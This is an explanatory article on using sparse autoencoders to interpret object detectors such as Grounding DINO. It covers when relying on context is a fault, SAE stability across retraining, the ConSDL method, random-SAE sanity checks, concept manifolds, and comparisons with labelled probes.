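Choi and colleagues also grouped test images by how strongly each showed the class's own concepts and its bias concepts. Across 34 image classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. This evidence is correlational, because the SAE belongs to CLIP rather than to the classifiers, and the study did not change any concept inside the classifiers. Photographs without the usual background may also be harder to classify for other reasons. This method could show how often phones appear with hands in Grounding DINO's training images, but not whether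 the detector uses the hands to detect phones.

### When is context a fault?

A detector that ignored context would make worse decisions about unclear objects. Suppose 60% of small dark rectangles in hands are phones, compared with 5% of those on shelves, and a blurry shine is four times as common on phones as on the other rectangles. A shiny rectangle in a hand then has an 86% chance of being a phone, while one on a shelf has a 17% chance. A detector that ignored the hand and the shelf would give both the same score.

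Relying on context becomes a fault when the context outweighs clear evidence from the object. Suppose the hand looks open and empty, and it is 100 times less likely to look that way when it holds a phone than when it doesn't. The chance of a phone should then fall from 60% to about 1.5%, and a detector that still confidently reports one is relying too much on the hand. The construction models made this kind of error. It was reasonable for them to use a worker's presence, since a worker can't be in danger without being there, but it should not have outweighed the distance.

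The same use of context can also cause errors when a detector moves to a new setting. Most surfboards in ordinary photographs appear with people, but a shop's stockroom may have hundreds of boards and no people. A detector that relies on people to recognize surfboards could do well on COCO but miss many of the boards in the stockroom.

Whether to correct a shortcut depends on how often it helps and how often it causes errors. In the invented phone example, ablating the hand unit prevents 40 false detections per 200 empty hands and loses 10 correct detections per 200 held phones. If both errors matter equally, ablation helps when there are fewer than four held phones for every empty hand. It would help a camera that checks whether drivers are using their phones, because most of the hands it records are empty. In a search through photographs of people making calls, it would remove more correct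 detections than false ones.

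## Do the concepts belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

An SAE's units depend on the model, but also on the SAE's random starting values, its size, and its assumption that each concept has a single direction. Frequently active units tend to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, while many rare ones do not. SAEs with random parts score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. These results come from language models, image models and artificial data, not object detectors.

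### Training the same SAE again

Two SAEs trained on the same vectors with the same settings can learn different units, because training starts from random values. The Kempner Institute measured this with five SAEs of 4,096 units each, trained on SigLIP2. To compare two SAEs, it paired each unit in one with a different unit in the other, choosing the pairs that made the total similarity as high as possible:

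stability = average cosine similarity between paired directions

Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their units are in a different order. The average score was 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 most active units in each SAE, which supply about 99% of all activation.

Such scores need to be compared with chance, because choosing the best partners from thousands of units gives some similarity even between unrelated dictionaries. Two sets of 2,048 random directions in Grounding DINO's 256 dimensions would score about 0.2.

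A unit with low average activation can still be important. A unit for wheelchairs, for example, might be active in only one photograph in a thousand but matter a great deal in that photograph. The problem could be worse in a detector, where nearly all of the 900 queries end as background or duplicates. The most active and stable units could represent kinds of background, and the hand unit could be among the less stable ones.

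To check whether the hand unit is an accident of a single training run, a researcher could train five SAEs on the same queries and look in each for a unit with a similar direction that is active on the same boxes. If all five had one, it would not be an accident. If only one did, the detector might still represent hands, since another SAE could split the same information between units for fingers and palms.

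### A more consistent method

In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, proposed a method called ConSDL that gives more consistent results. An ordinary SAE's encoder estimates the strengths of all units in one step. ConSDL has no encoder and instead searches, separately for each vector x, for the non-negative strengths z that minimise

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

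The penalty makes the strengths too small, so ConSDL keeps the units it has selected and recalculates their strengths without the penalty. It then updates the directions in D. An extra term in the loss pushes apart directions that are almost the same and active on the same vector.

On artificial data with known directions, ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well when there were relatively few directions and all were about equally common, but much worse otherwise. Recalculating the directions' strengths after training helped only if the SAE had already found the right directions. With about 3,000 true directions, recalculating raised a ReLU SAE's correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With about 9,000, a TopK SAE's correlation stayed at 0.05.

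Choi and colleagues also tested ConSDL on two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models. The average similarity of ConSDL's directions between runs was 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The similarity of strengths improved more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best. With 12,288 units on CLIP, about 9,000 ConSDL units had a similarity above 0.7 between runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Some ConSDL units were also more specific. For example, one ReLU unit responded to beer-related objects in general, while similar ConSDL units responded to bottle necks, bubbles or beer in a glass.

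Consistency does not prove that the units are right. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time, but those directions need not be concepts. Duplicate units can also raise the consistency score. A simpler version of ConSDL, without the recalculation or the extra loss term, scored 0.84 on CLIP with three quarters of its units duplicated, while the full method scored 0.78. ConSDL takes more computation to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

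### SAEs with random parts

If an SAE's test scores show that it has found the model's concepts, an SAE prevented from learning properly should score much lower. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They made three restricted versions of each SAE. One had fixed random directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and the third could move its directions only slightly from their random starting values.

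The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma. The detection classifier used the single best unit for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score combines how often an edit changed the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, with how often it left other facts about Paris alone.

| SAE | Variance reproduced | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
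| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each of 200 units and predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

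These versions are less random than they sound. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting one. The encoder, which determines what activates each unit, also trains freely in this version. A fixed random encoder is therefore a stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of the units in that test scored above 70%. Across both models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons of detection and editing.

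Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. A score of 0.72 is weak evidence of learned concepts if a mostly random SAE scores 0.69.

They also tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Nandigramwar and colleagues used TopK, but its higher score is little reassurance, because on Gemma the restricted versions of TopK also came close to the fully trained one.

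There is much less evidence from images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated their units. Some trained units were clearer at two layers, but many units at the other two were ambiguous. The researchers report no scores for this comparison.

A related control randomises the model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites work by Heap and colleagues on SAEs trained on language models with random weights. In several settings, these SAEs scored similarly on interpretability to SAEs trained on normal models. One likely reason is that even an untrained network preserves much of its input, so a given word produces similar vectors each time.

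An untrained detector could also preserve colours and edges, so a unit for a figure on a green background might appear even if the detector had learned nothing about sport. A unit for hands in many poses and lighting conditions would be harder to explain this way.

A control for the hand unit would also take little work. A researcher could draw random directions in the 256-dimensional query space, collect the 64 boxes that extend furthest along each, and mix these sets with the SAE's. People would then rate the sets without knowing where each came from. Boxes around hands probably have similar vectors, so if one hand ranks highly along a random direction, many others could too.

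### Concepts that form curves

A model may represent a concept that varies continuously as a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports manifolds for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Gradually moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the manifold's shape affects the output.

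Suppose a detector represents the direction a dog faces as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE with four units, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can represent every direction with at most two active units. For a dog facing 30 degrees, the units at 0 and 90 degrees have strengths of 0.87 and 0.5. Another SAE with units at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees works equally well, but people would give its units different names, and the closest units in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the existence of such equally good solutions could explain some of the differences between training runs.

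If the SAE may use only one unit per dog, it needs more units. With eight evenly spaced units, the squared error reaches 15% for the worst poses, and with 16 it reaches 4%. Each unit then covers a small range of poses, an arrangement called tiling. Kim and colleagues' curve units in image encoders look like an example, since each responded to a particular range of angles. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in practice, SAEs often mix narrow units with broader, overlapping ones, which makes the shape hard to see from any single unit.

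Curves also complicate editing. A dog facing 0 degrees has the vector (1, 0). Setting the 90-degree unit to 1 gives (1, 1), which points to 45 degrees and is 41% too long, so it matches no real pose. To turn the dog by 90 degrees, the researcher must also lower the 0-degree unit to zero.

This matters for boxes because their position, width and height vary continuously. If a detector represents position as a curve, an SAE might learn one unit for boxes near the left edge and another for boxes slightly further right. Ablating one of these units would not remove the position from the query, but it could produce a vector that matches no real position. The detector might then move the box or lower its score for reasons unrelated to the object inside it.

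Nandigramwar and colleagues used linear probes to recover box coordinates, but the model could still represent those coordinates along a curve. For example, the points (t, t²) lie on a curve, but a linear probe can read t perfectly from the first number.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed block-sparse methods, which replace single directions with small groups. In the simplest version, only the k groups with the largest combined strength remain active:

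strength of a group = √(z₁² + z₂² + …)

Within an active group, each value can vary freely and can be negative. One group of two directions would be enough for the dog example. The group's combined strength would show whether the concept is present, and the balance between its two values would give the angle.

On artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, the block-sparse methods recovered 93% to 97% of each concept's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favours the block-sparse methods because the data follow the structure they assume. Results from real vision models are more informative about detectors. In the image encoder DINOv3, most concepts had two to four dimensions, and some represented lighting or shadows. In the older image classifier InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous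 structure.

### Do measures of interpretability agree?

Another vision study suggests that no single standard score can show whether an SAE is interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues trained SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer.

The scoring method is adapted from one used for language models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model then uses the captions and activations from five images to explain what a unit responds to. From this explanation, a language model predicts the unit's activation on patches from five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method in a user study.

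Six common measures, including reconstruction error, the number of active units, and the MonoSemanticity score, did not correlate with one another or with the new score. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error is therefore not necessarily the easiest to interpret.

The new score also has a weakness, because it depends on what the captions mention. A unit that responds consistently to blurry or partly hidden objects could score poorly if the captions name only the objects. Such units may be common in a detector, which has to decide whether to draw a box around an unclear shape. Chiaburu and colleagues used datasets in which most images show a single main object, so the score would also need testing on crowded scenes.

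### When is a labelled probe better?

An ordinary probe is usually the better choice when the researcher knows which concept to look for and can label examples of it. The main evidence comes from language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to compare probes trained on a model's original activations with probes trained on the 16 or 128 SAE units whose activations differed most between the two answers.

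They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five ordinary methods would improve performance. With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse on average than an ordinary linear probe.

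SAE probes also often performed worse on unfamiliar data. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. In an object detector, a unit that responds to hands could similarly fail on gloved hands or infrared images.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2, then tested them on new datasets and unfamiliar attempts to disguise such requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data. Probes that used a few SAE units did almost as well on familiar data but worse on the new data. The team had expected the opposite. After these and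 other negative results, it made SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for investigating unexplained failures.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in the dataset. One of its most predictive units responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected such differences before comparing the probes, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can expose similar flaws. In one dataset, both an SAE unit and an ordinary probe helped them discover that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space.

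In a reply to the DeepMind post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that these experiments do not test whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts does not necessarily perform better on new data. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which units to keep or remove. Marks and colleagues had earlier done this to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without labels that isolated gender. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words later proved effective too.

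A probe for hands would be easy to make for a detector. Grounding DINO, prompted with "hand", could suggest boxes for a person to correct. The probe would need only 256 weights and a constant, and it could use information that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. Its training examples should include bare forearms, gloves and handheld objects without hands, so that it does not learn to recognise sleeves or phones instead. The same labels would also show how well the SAE's hand unit works.

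A probe can also detect information that the detector never uses, so it does not settle the shortcut question either, but it does provide another direction to edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B answers in. Editing with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. In the LLaVA experiment by Pach and colleagues, SAE units had the advantage because they disturbed the rest of the answer less. A detector study should therefore try both SAE units and directions found without an SAE.

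### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues argue that most negative results concern the wrong use of SAEs, which is detecting or producing a concept the researcher has already chosen. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find out which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline, without having to suggest even familiar ones, such as surprise, in advance.

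The hand unit fits this description. COCO has no label for hands, so nobody could have trained a hand probe on its labels alone. The SAE gave Nandigramwar and colleagues a specific hypothesis about false knife and phone detections, which is useful even if a probe trained on labelled hands later detects hands more accurately.

Finding this hypothesis may not have required an SAE. Someone who looked through a hundred false phone detections would probably notice the hands. To test this fairly, researchers could give two teams the same 1,000 confident false detections and 1,000 correct ones, covering many classes. One team would rank SAE units by how differently they respond to the two groups. The other would look at the images with help from a multimodal model. Each team would suggest 20 possible causes of the errors, and the researchers would test them all by changing the images.

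If 12 of the SAE team's suggestions held up and only five of the other team's did, the SAE would have been worth using. It is most likely to help find causes that are hard to see, such as an object's position or a faint texture. But people would also find the units that respond to these causes hardest to name.

Discovering a concept does not show that it is part of the detector's normal computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale of evidence that rates a name based only on selected strong examples as weak evidence and accurate predictions on new examples as moderate. Even a successful edit can mislead, as in work they describe by Makelov and colleagues, where an edit changed a language model's answer through a route the model did not normally use.

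A two-number activation shows how this could happen. Suppose the first number records whether a hand is present, and the detector ignores it. The second number is zero for every real image, but the detector adds it to the knife score. A box with a hand has the activation (2, 0). Ablating the direction (0.71, 0.71) changes this to (1, −1), so the knife score falls by 1. This looks like proof that the detector uses hands, even though it ignores the number that records them.

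An SAE is unlikely to learn exactly this direction, because reconstructing (2, 0) from (0.71, 0.71) alone leaves a squared error of half the squared length of (2, 0). Directions found by optimising an edit's effect are more likely to have this problem. Researchers can guard against it by checking whether the edited vectors resemble those from real images without hands.

### Tests for a detector

The existing evidence is uneven across types of model, and most of the comparisons with simpler methods come from text.

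| Question | Models tested so far | Test for Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Do units reappear after retraining? | Image encoders and language models | Train five SAEs and look for the hand unit in each |
| Do random versions do as well? | Language models, with a visual check on CLIP | Compare the hand unit with random directions |
| Do concepts form curves? | Language models, image encoders and an image generator | Move or turn one object and plot its query vectors |
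| Does an SAE beat a labelled probe? | Mostly language models | Test both on new photographs of hands |

A detector is especially suitable for testing for curves because its boxes provide exact measurements. A researcher could paste the same dog at 100 evenly spaced positions across a plain background and record the vector of the query that detects it each time. If the 100 vectors lay close to a straight line, a single direction could represent horizontal position. If they formed a curve, the researcher could count how many SAE units became active along it, then train a second SAE and check whether its units divided the curve in the same places.
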